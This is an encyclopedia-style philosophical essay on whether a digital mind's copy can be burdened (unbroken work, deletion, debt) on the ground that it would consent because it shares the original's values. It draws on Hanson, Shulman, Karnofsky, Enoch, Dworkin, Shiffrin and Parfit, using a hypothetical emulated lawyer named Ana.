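# Hypothetical consent from shared values as a justification for a digital copy's hardships

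## The argument and the cases it was made for

Hypothetical consent from shared values is a defence of making digital copies of a mind even though the copies will face hardship. A person who exists as software might decide to run a copy of herself that will work without rest, live for only an hour, or start life in debt. She cannot ask for the copy's consent beforehand, because it does not exist yet. According to the defence, she does not have to, because the copy will start with her values and so would agree to her plan, and a burden it would agree to does not wrong it. The problem is related to two older ones in moral philosophy: when anyone may act on permission that nobody has given, and what people owe to those they bring into existence. Writers on brain emulation have touched on it since at least 1994, usually while discussing something else.

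### What a digital copy is

An emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) proposed that engineers could build one by learning how the smallest working parts of a brain change state, mapping every such part in one person's head, and running the resulting model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain works at any higher level. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, note that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole brain of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. They say detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive, but think AI could speed up the work.

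An emulation is easy to copy. A machine reads its state and writes that state to new hardware while the first version keeps running. The *original* is the mind that someone copies, both before and after the copying. The *copy* is the new mind, which starts with the original's memories, character and values and then runs separately. The *copier* is whoever decides to make the copy. This is often the original, but it could also be a company that holds the file.

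Hanson expected the two minds to be identical at the moment of creation and then to diverge as their experiences differed. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume much the same about a person and that person's first emulation. The emulation begins with the person's memories, personality and values, and its own experiences then shape it. Hanson uses "values" to include preferences and desires as well as moral convictions, so a copy inherits the original's wish for a quiet evening along with the original's belief in justice.

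AI systems raise the same problem, if they have interests. Bradley and Saad discuss emulations and near-future successors of today's language models. Both would cost far more to develop than to run, and their makers could mass-produce them as cheap labour.

A copy in this sense is much more than today's chatbots and cloned voices that imitate real people. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), an essay on digital versions of Holocaust witnesses, adopts a definition of such "digital duplicates" as partial, at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. The questions of consent there concern the person being duplicated, such as whether a company may clone an actor's voice or whether relatives can agree on behalf of the dead. A full copy is a second party with something at stake, and its consent is a separate matter from the original's.

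In a simple hypothetical case, a client asks Ana, an emulated lawyer, for sixty days of unbroken document review. Ana makes a copy of herself to do the work and deletes the copy when the review ends. She collects the fee, which she means to give to a cause she values. The copy experiences the review as sixty days, but at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), treats as typical for emulations, it would take less than an hour and a half of clock time. The copy gets no wage and no life afterwards. Almost the only justification Ana could offer it is that the money goes to a cause they both value.

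### What consent does

Consent changes what one person may do to another. A surgeon who cuts a patient open without permission commits a serious wrong, but the same cut wrongs nobody if the patient has agreed to it. On the usual philosophical account, people hold claims against one another, such as claims not to be cut, forced to work or killed, and consent waives a claim. Waiving a claim does not lessen the burden, so a patient who consented to surgery is as sore the next day as one who did not. If consent can help Ana, then, it helps by removing the copy's complaint against her, without making day thirty-seven of the document review any shorter.

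Several different things go by the name of consent in writing about digital minds, and the defence works with only one of them.

*Actual consent* is permission that the affected person gives while understanding what they are agreeing to and being free to refuse. Ana's copy would give it if, on its first morning, someone explained the sixty days and the deletion and offered a real way out, and the copy said yes. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if the AI is capable of consenting. They add that even informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests.

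*Prior consent* is permission that a person gives ahead of time, as a patient does before an anaesthetic. It works because the patient who signs is the same person who wakes up. Ana's signature could give consent for her copy only if she and the copy are also one person. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the IEET, Martine Rothblatt maintains that people and their software counterparts are one person in this way. Rothblatt also describes *proxy consent*, in which somebody else decides for a mind that cannot yet decide for itself. Parents can agree to experimental treatment for a newborn, and Rothblatt proposes that an ethics committee could likewise agree to the first awakening of a digital mind, provided that it considers that mind's best interests and is not mainly concerned with the experiment's success.

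*Hypothetical consent* is the permission a person would give if someone asked under stated conditions. The person has not actually given it, and the claim that they would can be true even if no one ever asks. Medicine uses a closely related idea called *substituted judgment*. When a patient is unconscious, relatives and doctors may try to work out what that patient would choose, given the patient's own values. Ana reasons in a similar way about her copy, except that she gets her answer by consulting herself.

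The copy might also give *later approval*, judging on day forty that it is glad to exist or glad about the donation. Ana had already acted by then, so this approval cannot have been the permission she acted on. Bostrom and Shulman want AIs to be likely to approve of their own creation, and they list this separately from consent to work. They would still avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

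### The argument in steps

Ana's defence, put at its most explicit, runs as follows.

1. When the copy starts to run, it has the same values as the original.
2. Those values favour making the copy and accepting the burdens that come with it.
3. So the copy would agree to those burdens if someone asked.
4. A burden that a person would agree to does not wrong that person.
5. So the original's choice is enough, and nobody has to obtain the copy's own consent.

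This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the writers discussed here sets out all five steps together. They supply pieces of it, mostly while trying to forecast what an economy of emulations would look like. A forecast needs only the first three steps, which address the psychological question of whether copies would go along with a plan. Premise 4 adds the moral claim.

The argument deserves a hearing because Ana has good evidence of what the copy would accept. Parents who wonder whether a future child would accept some hardship are guessing about a stranger. Relatives at a bedside have old conversations and perhaps a document to go on. Ana can inspect the very mind in question. In a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines digital people who copy themselves to try things out, such as several years of meditation, and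 wonders why the copies would cooperate. One answer is that people could judge the odds by examining their own state of mind, since the copy would share it. Karnofsky does not infer that a copy who would cooperate has no complaint. Karnofsky also warns in the same piece that experiments on digital people could lead to an enormous amount of abuse if informed consent were not protected.

### Where the reasoning appears

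Hanson's 1994 article describes a lawyer who is an upload, his word for an emulation, and who has no particular wish to see more people like herself. Someone else offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she judged that the copy would consider its life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. For that, the copy's wages, plus the interest on any money it started with, would have to cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, the copy could even start in debt. A lender could advance the price of its new brain and body, and the copy might still find life worth living while it paid off the loan.

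Hanson was interested in how this affects wages. Even a few lawyers who reason this way will keep copying themselves until pay drops to near the lowest level that any one of them will accept, at which point a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of the same woman. He conceded that some uploads, perhaps most, would reject the reasoning. Later in the article, he makes something closer to a moral claim: wealth per head may fall among heavily copied uploads, but this would not be bad from their point of view, since their choice indicates that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. But the original made that choice, and most of those who end up poorer are copies. Reading the original's choice as the copies' preference requires at least the first three steps of the argument, which Hanson takes in a single sentence.

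His lawyer also has an easier case than Ana does. The lawyer wants to know whether the copy will think its life worth having, so she is predicting its later approval. That copy also gets a career in return for its debt, while Ana's gets sixty days of document work.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes emulations closer to Ana's. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. People's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so to raise productivity, such a group would save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy straight afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of under an hour or so, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers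 of short-lived minds. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion willingly, while emulations that cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape.

In Shulman's account, that willingness is compatible with different views of death. Some members might believe that a sufficiently similar copy preserves everything that matters about them, so they lose little by being deleted. Others might see deletion as a real death and accept it anyway. Shulman's example is a soldier prepared to die for her country, who might be prepared to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies are there to take up her projects and commitments. The soldier illustrates the argument better, because her willingness depends on her values and not on an unusual theory of death. Shulman also briefly mentions another reason to accept deletion, which is that deleting a copy early stops its values from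 changing.

Shulman's paper forecasts which emulations would win out in competition and does not defend deleting them. It also differs from Ana's defence in that its copies are themselves willing, at the time, to be deleted. That is actual consent or something close to it, and if copies could be relied on to give it, hypothetical consent would be unnecessary.

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that most of the gains Shulman describes do not require devotion to a group, because property rights, contracts and trade can deliver them cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not grow enough food on their land. Hanson says emulations have an advantage over farmers because copies can agree to the "terms" of their lives before anyone creates them. An emulation would agree that it starts with certain resources and that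 its life will end when it can no longer pay to live.

Of all these passages, this one comes nearest to the full argument, but it treats the hard part very briefly. Before the copying only the original exists, so only the original can agree to anything. Hanson's sentence makes sense if the original's agreement counts as the copy's. It might count for at least two reasons, since the two could be the same person or could simply have the same values. Hanson does not choose between these. Only the second leads to Ana's defence, because the first would make the agreement prior consent.

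*The Age of Em* describes such arrangements as part of everyday life. Hanson describes "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday, retire or end by its close, and do most of the work in the emulation economy. He expects emulations to think of a spur's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. He also expects those who can veto copies of themselves to feel a stronger ownership of their existence. That veto belongs to a mind that already exists when a copy is proposed, so a spur could use it to prevent further copies but not its own creation.

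Karnofsky's is the only case in which the copy objects. The second sketch in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a digital person with a deadline who orders a temporary copy after half-listening to the company's explanation. The copy wakes up in a hotel room and learns from the original, over a video call, that it will spend its whole life writing the first half of a report and then having a good dinner. "We signed up for this!" the original protests. The copy complains that it had wanted to make a copy and never wanted to be one.

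The original tries any argument available, telling the copy that going to sleep tonight will be no different from going to sleep on any other night, and that people they both care about are counting on the report. The second argument appeals to shared values and is more or less what Ana would have to tell her copy. Karnofsky imagines that some copies would give in at this point. The company gives the others two alternatives. They can retire to a slower-running community once the work is done, or live an ordinary full-speed life as something like the original's twin, on condition that neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again. The sketch starts from the original's choice, but Karnofsky closes by asking which option the copy would take.

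### Which step each objection attacks

Premise 1 is strongest when the copy wakes up and weakens from then on. Only the copy experiences the document review, and by the last evening, when it faces deletion, it may no longer want everything Ana wanted when she took the job. Objections based on *divergence*, the growing difference between copy and original, therefore tend to focus on the last day rather than the first.

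The move from premise 2 to step 3 runs into trouble from the copy's first minute, because some values refer to whoever holds them. Ana wants not to suffer and not to die, and the plan satisfies both wishes because the copy will suffer and die instead of her. Her copy inherits the same two wishes, and the plan frustrates both. Karnofsky's copy makes this point in one line. Two minds with identical values can thus give opposite answers to the same proposal, because the proposal treats them differently. The soldier avoids this problem because she already puts her country above her own survival, and would do so whichever copy she turned out to be. Whether Ana is like the soldier depends on Ana's own values, and most people are probably not like the soldier.

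The problem with step 5 is that Ana decides what her copy would say and collects the fee if the answer is yes. Even if she is honest, she may settle on the answer that suits her. Feygin and colleagues raise a legal version of this worry when they ask whether an emulation has to fulfil a contract that it "had no part in signing". A defender could reply, along Rothblatt's lines, that the copy did sign, because it is the same person as the original. Whether or not that reply works, it abandons hypothetical consent and relies entirely on a theory of personal identity.

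A copier could exploit premise 4 most easily. A company might look for originals who would agree to almost anything, or train them until they did, and then truthfully report that their copies would consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn about engineered consent for this reason. Later approval is a weak safeguard here, because training that produces agreement could also produce approval.

A more basic doubt about premise 4, which does not depend on computers or tampering, is that knowing someone would consent may not replace asking them. A man who would happily lend his neighbour his car still has a complaint if the neighbour takes it without asking. The neighbour knew he would have said yes, but the car was his to lend. If the same holds for sixty days of a copy's life, Ana could be right about everything her copy values and what it would say, and still wrong it by not asking.

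## When imagined consent can replace real consent

The neighbour who took the man's car could have asked him first, because the man was at home. When people have no chance to ask for permission, most of us think that it is sometimes not wrong to act without it.

### The unconscious patient

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and whose life a blood transfusion will save. Doctors normally need a patient's permission for a transfusion. She cannot give it, but she surely would if she were awake, and that seems to be enough to justify treating her.

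Medical rules allow imagined consent to replace real consent within limits. *Decision making and consent*, from the UK's General Medical Council, lets doctors treat an unconscious patient whose wishes they cannot find out, but only with what is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent a serious decline. If they have several options, they should choose the one that least restricts her freedom, including her future choices. American law has a similar emergency exception. According to the LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception*, it is based on the premise that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care just because she was too incapacitated to agree. The exception does not cover routine care for patients who can never consent. They should have a legal guardian.

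Small changes to the case remove the permission. If the patient is awake, the doctor has to ask her, and if she will wake in an hour and the transfusion can wait that long, he has to wait. A surgeon who notices during an operation that he could also straighten her nose has to leave it alone, even if he is sure she would like the result. Imagined consent seems to work in the original case because nobody can ask the patient, delay would seriously harm her, and the treatment prevents something much worse than the needle.

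The emergency doctor usually knows nothing about the patient's values, so he guesses her answer from what nearly anyone would want. This raises the question of whether "she would have consented" adds anything to "it will save her life". Enoch tests this by supposing that the patient is instead a Christian Scientist whose religion commits her to refusing blood. Neither woman has consented or refused, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. Yet the doctor has some reason to hesitate over the Christian Scientist that he does not have with the other patient. Enoch is sure that this reason exists but unsure whether it is strong enough to make the transfusion wrong. The natural way to describe the reason is that the Christian Scientist would have refused the transfusion, while the other patient would have agreed to it.

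A similar case reached the Ontario Court of Appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). In June 1979, Dr. Shulman gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was bleeding heavily after a car accident, although he knew she carried a card refusing transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness. The court upheld a finding of battery against him and an award of $20,000 for her mental distress. But Malette's card was an actual refusal, so a Witness without one would have been closer to Enoch's patient.

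### Dworkin's objection

The best-known attack on hypothetical consent is Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls in political philosophy. Rawls had defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they had to agree on rules without knowing their own talents, tastes and ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and that it cannot bind anybody because nobody ever made it.

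He illustrates the point with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, the players find that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. Telling him that he would have accepted this rule before the game is no use, since he never did accept it. His opponent can tell him that throwing in the hand is fair, and that only someone with money at stake would disagree. That is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the imaginary agreement.

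Dworkin then supposes instead that the player would have accepted the rule beforehand only because his opponent insisted on it and he badly wanted a game. The player can now admit that he would have agreed, and count himself lucky that nobody raised the subject. This version should worry Ana, because a newly woken copy with no money, no home and no alternative except deletion might well agree to sixty days of document review. With so few choices, its agreement would be rather poor evidence that Ana was treating it properly.

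Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient. If a bleeding man would have wanted a transfusion, that helps to justify the doctor in giving one, even if the man later converts to another religion and condemns it. The man's will favoured the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

Rawls's argument lacks this match in time, and Dworkin uses a painting to show why that matters. In his example, the owner would have sold the painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its worth, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday. Imagined consent counts only if the person would give it at the time someone acts on it. If Ana is right about what her copy would say on its first morning,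 that excuses, at best, how she treats it that morning. To justify how she treats it on day thirty-seven, she needs to know what it would say then.

The poker game also contains a more general objection, which Enoch sets out in steps. Applied to the unconscious patient, it goes like this.

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because she wants to live, loves her family and has things to finish.
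3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because she wants to live, loves her family and has things to finish.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify the transfusion.

Enoch is willing to grant everything up to step 4, but he thinks step 5 does not follow. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Any of several physical structures may make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves, since any of those structures would have had the same effect on the organism. Solubility then explains the effect better than the particular structure does, even though the structure is more basic. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear, love of life, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper.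 If the doctor may proceed whenever the patient would have agreed, whatever the motive, then the patient's hypothetical agreement matters in its own right. This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter, and whether it does in a particular case depends on the details.

Ana needs this possibility more than the doctor does. The doctor can appeal to the patient's reasons, because saving her life is a good enough reason to act, and the poker player's opponent can appeal to fairness. If Ana's copy would agree, it would be because it cares about the cause that will get the fee. But the worth of the cause does not entitle Ana to sixty days of anyone's labour, and she could not conscript a stranger for it. So if the copy's hypothetical consent counts for nothing by itself, she has very little else to justify making the copy do the work.

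### What people want from consent

Enoch argues that whether something imagined can legitimately replace something real depends on why anyone wanted the real thing. For example, water that would have been there under other conditions can't quench anyone's thirst. He therefore asks why actual consent matters, and finds two different concerns that are both called autonomy.

Enoch reaches one of them by adding a patient who is terrified of needles. Like the Christian Scientist, this man would refuse the transfusion if he were awake, yet giving it to him while he is unconscious seems much less troubling. Enoch rejects some simple explanations for this difference. It cannot be that only one of them would refuse, since both would. It cannot be that the man's fear is irrational, because we can suppose that her religion is irrational too. Nor does it depend on how they will feel afterwards, because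 the difference remains even if the Christian Scientist turns out to be happy about the transfusion.

Enoch's own explanation is that her refusal is central to who she is and his is not. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he explains this in terms of desires about desires. She wants to refuse blood and wants to have that desire. The man wants to avoid the needle but would like to lose his fear of it, and he may hope that his wish to live will be stronger. Giving her the transfusion goes against a commitment at the centre of her life, while giving it to him overrides a feeling he regards as a nuisance. Enoch calls this concern *non-alienation*, meaning that people should be able to live by their deep commitments.

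The other concern is *sovereignty*, or having the final say. Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes will not pass him the salt. If he explains that he understands the risk and still wants it, and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy because what he eats is his decision, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake.

Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because a doctor can find out what a patient deeply cares about and act on it while the patient is asleep. It cannot serve sovereignty, because if a decision is someone's to make, what they would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch thinks this is why hypothetical consent can never replace actual consent to sex. He says much the same about politics, arguing that a dictator remains a dictator even if his policies match everyone's deepest commitments.

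Ana may have a respectable case on non-alienation. If she is as devoted to her cause as the Christian Scientist is to her faith, the copy will share that devotion, so work for the cause will at least fit with what it cares about. A copy of someone indifferent to the cause would have the further complaint that the work doesn't fit its values, even though neither copy has consented to anything. But if Ana took the job mainly because she hates disappointing clients, a trait she wishes she didn't have, then the copy's willingness would resemble the fear of needles and deserve about as much weight.

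A person may also give an answer that conflicts with their commitments. Enoch imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would beg for a blood transfusion when facing death. If the man is unconscious, Enoch does not know whether the doctor should follow his faith or the answer he would have given, and suspects that both matter. Ana knows a great deal about what her copy values, but her argument relies on what it would say. Like this man, the copy might be fully devoted to the cause and still say no when it hears about the sixty days.

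Sovereignty is a bigger problem for Ana. Enoch does not discuss labour, but he says a transfusion is easier to justify without consent than sex is, partly because the doctor has a powerful reason to act and is acting for the patient's own good. Ana is acting for a client and a cause. Her plan also takes up every waking hour the copy will ever have, so the decision seems to belong to the copy at least as much as the salt belongs to Enoch. Like the man whose neighbour took his car, the copy could resent not being asked even if it would have said yes.

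Still, Enoch thinks sovereignty does not matter in the same way while a patient is unconscious. She is making no decision that the doctor could overrule. A copy that nobody has started yet is also making no decisions, so Ana can rely to some extent on imagined consent until the copy wakes.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

Hospitals have had to turn these ideas into procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for people who decide on a patient's behalf. Under the substituted judgment standard, they try to choose as the patient would. Under the best interests standard, they ask what would be good for her, often in general terms such as freedom from pain and the recovery of her abilities.

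Substituted judgment is a way of respecting a patient's autonomy after she can no longer exercise it, while the best-interests standard aims to do her good, so the two can lead to opposite decisions. A relative using substituted judgment would refuse blood for the Christian Scientist, while one considering only her physical recovery would accept it.

On the usual legal view, a patient's own written instructions come first, then substituted judgment, and best interests only when neither is available. For people who have never been able to make such decisions, such as infants, the best-interests standard applies from the start, because they have no past choices to reconstruct and no autonomy to extend. According to the encyclopedia, this line may not be sharp, because a child who cannot weigh a complicated treatment may still care very much about painting or dancing, and a good decision would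 take account of that. On its account, though, doing so reflects a richer view of what is good for the child, which is still different from respecting a choice the child would have made.

Ana's copy does not fit either group. Before it wakes, it has never decided anything, like an infant. But we can know its values in full, whereas we can know those of an adult in a coma only imperfectly and those of an infant not at all. If the copy counts as Ana herself, her past choices are its past choices and substituted judgment applies easily, but that is an argument about identity. If it is someone new, the usual ground for substituted judgment is missing, because it has no autonomy of its own yet for Ana to carry forward. A defender could reply that the standard excludes infants only because they have no values to reconstruct. I think this reading is at least as natural as one that requires past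 autonomy, and it would let the copy in.

The best-interests standard gives Ana little support, because no one would choose sixty days of unbroken work followed by deletion for the copy's own good. Rothblatt's ethics committee, which has to consider the new mind's best interests, would probably turn her down. She has to rely on substituted judgment, which allows for people who willingly do things that are bad for them, and hope that her copy is one of them.

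Both standards also apply only to patients who cannot decide. The hardest disputes about them concern dementia. Suppose a woman wrote that she did not want doctors to prolong her life if she lost the intellect she prized. She now has dementia, but she enjoys gardening and music and shows no wish to die. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Dworkin gives priority to her earlier wishes because she has lost the capacity for autonomy. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replies that her present values should guide her care as long as she can still value things. Ana cannot use either view to overrule a working copy, because it can reason as well as she can and has values of its own.

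### Shiffrin's doubts about creating people

A copy does not exist until Ana makes it. In that respect it is more like a child than a patient, who already exists when the doctor treats her. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin examined whether parents can rely on a child's hypothetical consent.

Shiffrin thinks that a rescuer may break a drowning woman's arm if there is no other way to pull her out, but that nobody may break a stranger's arm to give her a better memory or twenty more IQ points, even if these would be worth a broken arm to her. Shiffrin calls such gains "pure benefits", because they do not remove or prevent harm. In her example, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who do not need it. He drops cubes of gold from a plane, taking care to avoid everyone,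 but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off overall, but Wealthy has still wronged him. Parents do something similar when they expose a child to the harms of life for the sake of its benefits.

Parents might answer that the child would agree to the bargain. Shiffrin gives four reasons to distrust this answer. First, the child will suffer no great harm if the parents do not create it. Second, it may suffer severe harm if they do. Third, it can escape life only by making a large sacrifice. Fourth, the parents' guess about its consent is not based on any features of the individual who will have to live with the result.

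Copying addresses the last of these. In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* (2018), Asheel Singh distinguishes hypothetical consent based on a particular person's aims from that based on goods everyone ought to want. Singh thinks parents cannot use the first kind because a nonexistent child has no preferences, and because siblings often turn out very differently from each other and from what their parents expected. Ana's copy does not exist yet either, but Ana already has the preferences it will wake up with and can consult them.

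It is less clear how much this helps her. Singh imagines a version of Wealthy who knows some of the islanders so well that he can say with great confidence that they would accept the risk for a chance at the gold. Singh allows that this might change our view of what Wealthy did, but perhaps only by reducing what he owes to anyone he hits, so that dropping the gold might still be wrong.

Nothing bad was going to happen to the copy if Ana turned down the job, so she cannot claim to be rescuing it. If the documents could reveal a contaminated batch of medicine, she would have a strong reason to get through them quickly to protect the patients at risk. But that reason would have little to do with what the copy would agree to.

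Shiffrin does leave room for Ana's argument. She says people may presume consent to a harm that prevents a greater one, and should presume refusal when a harm only brings benefits. But she applies these presumptions when specific information about the person's will is missing, and Ana has plenty of it. Because Ana isn't rescuing anyone, she needs better evidence than a doctor does, and copying may supply it. Even so, Wealthy was at least trying to benefit the islanders, while the copy's main reward is to see money go to a cause it likes.

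On severity, making a copy is easier to justify than having a child in one way and harder in another. Parents cannot rule out disease, accidents or heartbreak, while Ana can set most of the conditions of her copy's life and keep it free from pain. But the philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Singh discusses, argues that parents usually only expose their children to harm rather than impose it. Ana cannot use this defence, because she is making the copy for the sixty days and has scheduled its deletion, which may be a form of death.

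Singh asks how bad a harm can be before hypothetical consent no longer justifies it, and gives an example where such consent does seem to be enough. Tourists are asleep on a train as a magnificent sunset is about to end. Their guide has no time to wake them one by one, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat. The passengers would have little reason to complain. If the current risked burning or scarring them, however, the guide could no longer assume that they would all agree. By this standard, Ana could probably make a copy to spend a pleasant minute choosing between two wordings of a letter, provided that the copy did not then face deletion. Sixty days of document review would be much harder to justify as a minor harm like the shock.

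Other replies to Shiffrin help parents more than they help Ana. Rivka Weinberg argues that parents may act paternalistically because children do not have rights of consent. Singh answers that serious harms need a justification whether or not the person has such rights. Ana cannot use Weinberg's argument anyway, since her copy wakes up as a competent adult. DeGrazia also gives weight to parents' freedom to have children. Ana could claim a similar freedom to copy herself, although it would be odd if that freedom included a right to the copy's labour.

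Shiffrin permits procreation on the condition that parents share or relieve the burdens their children face. Singh doubts that later compensation can make an act permissible if it was wrong at the time. Ana faces a more practical difficulty, since she can compensate a copy only if she keeps it running after the job instead of deleting it.

The remaining factor, how hard it is to escape, is the one Ana has the most power to change. A person can leave life only by dying, and a copy whose only way out of the document review is early deletion is in the same position. But emulations could have better exits, such as the retirement or ordinary life that Karnofsky's company offers. A copy that can take either of these at any time has a much weaker complaint about how it began, provided it knows about the exit and can use it without Ana's permission. The copy is then deciding for itself whether to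 stay, and Ana is relying much less on what she imagined it would say.

### Once the copy is awake

A doctor can rely on an unconscious patient's imagined consent only until she wakes up, even if the doctor has guessed her wishes correctly. The General Medical Council requires doctors to tell her what they did and why as soon as she has recovered enough to understand, and to discuss any further treatment with her.

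Ana's copy can talk from its first morning, so the same limit applies almost at once. Hypothetical consent can cover the decision to create the copy and the short time before it can answer, but not the document review. All three features that excused the doctor are missing by then, because Ana can ask the copy, it is in no danger, and waiting for its answer would barely delay the work. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute explanation would take 0.6 seconds of real time. The copy could have a whole day to think it over, and the client would lose less than a minute and a half.

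Ana might object that asking is pointless when she already knows the answer. But if she does know it, asking takes almost no effort. The salt example also suggests that a predictable answer still matters, because it settles the question in a way that a prediction does not. Whether to have the salt is still Enoch's decision, even if his daughter knows he will insist on it.

Asking would take up a larger share of a copy's life in Shulman's superorganisms, which start a fresh copy for each short task. Ten minutes of explanation would use up a sixth of an hour-long life. To save time, a group might ask one copy and assume that the rest, started from the same saved state, would answer alike. That answer would be excellent evidence about the others, far better than a relative has when deciding for a patient, but the consent would still be hypothetical for every copy except the one that answered.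 A copier also could not avoid the problem by building copies that have no way to reply, just as a surgeon who sedates a patient to stop her from objecting cannot use her unconsciousness as an excuse.

Some burdens fall on a copy before anyone can ask whether it accepts them. The copy of Hanson's lawyer wakes up without her job, her spouse or her paintings, and refusing would not bring them back. If anything justifies that loss, it has to be hypothetical consent alone. A starting debt is different, because a copy could wake up, hear the terms and decline them, as long as someone else covers the cost of its hardware. If nobody has set aside money for a copy that refuses, its only alternative to the debt is deletion, and its agreement means about as little as that of Dworkin's card player, who would have accepted any rule to get a game.

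## Whether the original's choice is the copy's own earlier choice

Ana's defender can argue that the copy has already said yes, so there is no need to guess what it would say. On its first morning, the copy remembers the client's call, weighing the sixty days against the donation, and deciding to go ahead. If these are memories of its own decision, Ana has its actual prior consent, not just hypothetical consent. But this argument works only if the copy is the person who decided, and if the decision is binding even when the copy now wants to take it back.

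### One person in two places

Rothblatt argues most directly that the original's choice is the copy's own. Her 2011 essay for the IEET discusses *mindclones*, digital versions of living people built from records of their memories and ways of thinking. She regards the original and the mindclone as one person, so she thinks the original's request to switch the mindclone on is all the consent anyone needs. She compares this to cosmetic surgery. A woman may authorise one operation on her face or twenty-two, even if her friends would hardly recognise her afterwards. Rothblatt thinks people are also entitled to go from one instance of themselves to two.

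Rothblatt applies this to suffering too. If a mindclone feels pain or fear on waking, she says, it happens to "an existing soul" that now runs in both a brain and a computer. She compares the experience to a harrowing education. Reading about atrocities once made her cry, and she cannot say she is better off for it, but she knew what she was getting into. A digital mind not modelled on anyone would be someone new, and she would put its creation through a much slower ethical review.

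The comparison with surgery fits Ana's plan less well. The woman who wakes up with a sore face also gets the new face, but one of Ana's successors does sixty days of document review while the other keeps her home and hands over the donation. Rothblatt also has in mind mindclones that go on living, so that people could fit twice as much into a day and outlast their bodies. Even for surgery, she requires that doctors not harm a patient without a compensating benefit.

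Rothblatt supports the claim that the two are one person by quoting Douglas Hofstadter, who describes each of us as a collage of habits, jokes and hopes picked up from other people. If we are made of other people, she reasons, a mindclone copied largely from one person must be much more a part of that person. But this kind of closeness comes in degrees. Ana's mother may have shaped half of Ana's habits, but she cannot consent to an operation for her adult daughter.

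### Who agreed, when one person becomes two

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the same question by imagining an operation in which a surgeon divides his brain and puts one half into the body of each of his two brothers. People have survived losing half their brain, so if only one transplant succeeded, it seems clear that Parfit would wake up in that brother's body. When both succeed, two people wake up who remember his life and believe they are him.

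On Rothblatt's view, both are right and there is still only one person. Parfit grants that this view is coherent, but he thinks it badly distorts the idea of a person. The two could live at opposite ends of the Earth, change in appearance, and fail to recognise each other when they met years later. If they then played tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing himself while believing he faced a stranger. Ana and her copy would reach this stage sooner, because within an hour and a half of clock time the copy would have two months of experiences that Ana knew nothing about.

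Parfit also rejects the idea that he would be just one of the two, because nothing could make him one rather than the other. He thinks the best description is that he would be neither, although he does not think much depends on it. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, anyone who knew the details knew what had happened, whether or not they said that the old party had survived. According to Parfit, what matters in survival is that a future person's memories, intentions and character are suitably connected to one's own. He calls this *relation R*. Identity is relation R plus the fact that it holds with only one future person, and he thinks that extra fact matters little or not at all. So division is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who dreads division as death is like someone who thinks a drug that doubles his remaining years will kill him, except that with division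 the extra years run side by side.

On this view, the woman who took the client's call agreed to the review, and neither the copy nor the Ana who stays at home is strictly her. But if relation R carries what matters in survival, perhaps it also carries consent to both of them, which would rescue part of the defence. Parfit does not discuss consent here, but he asks whether Lefty, one of his successors, would deserve punishment for a crime Parfit committed before the division. Someone who believes in souls could say no, since Lefty did not exist at the time. Someone who thinks identity consists only of connections such as relation R could say that Lefty deserves it, or that nobody ever deserves punishment for anything. Parfit considers both answers defensible and knows of no argument that settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes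 everyday thinking as stricter, holding people responsible for a past act only if they are the same person who did it.

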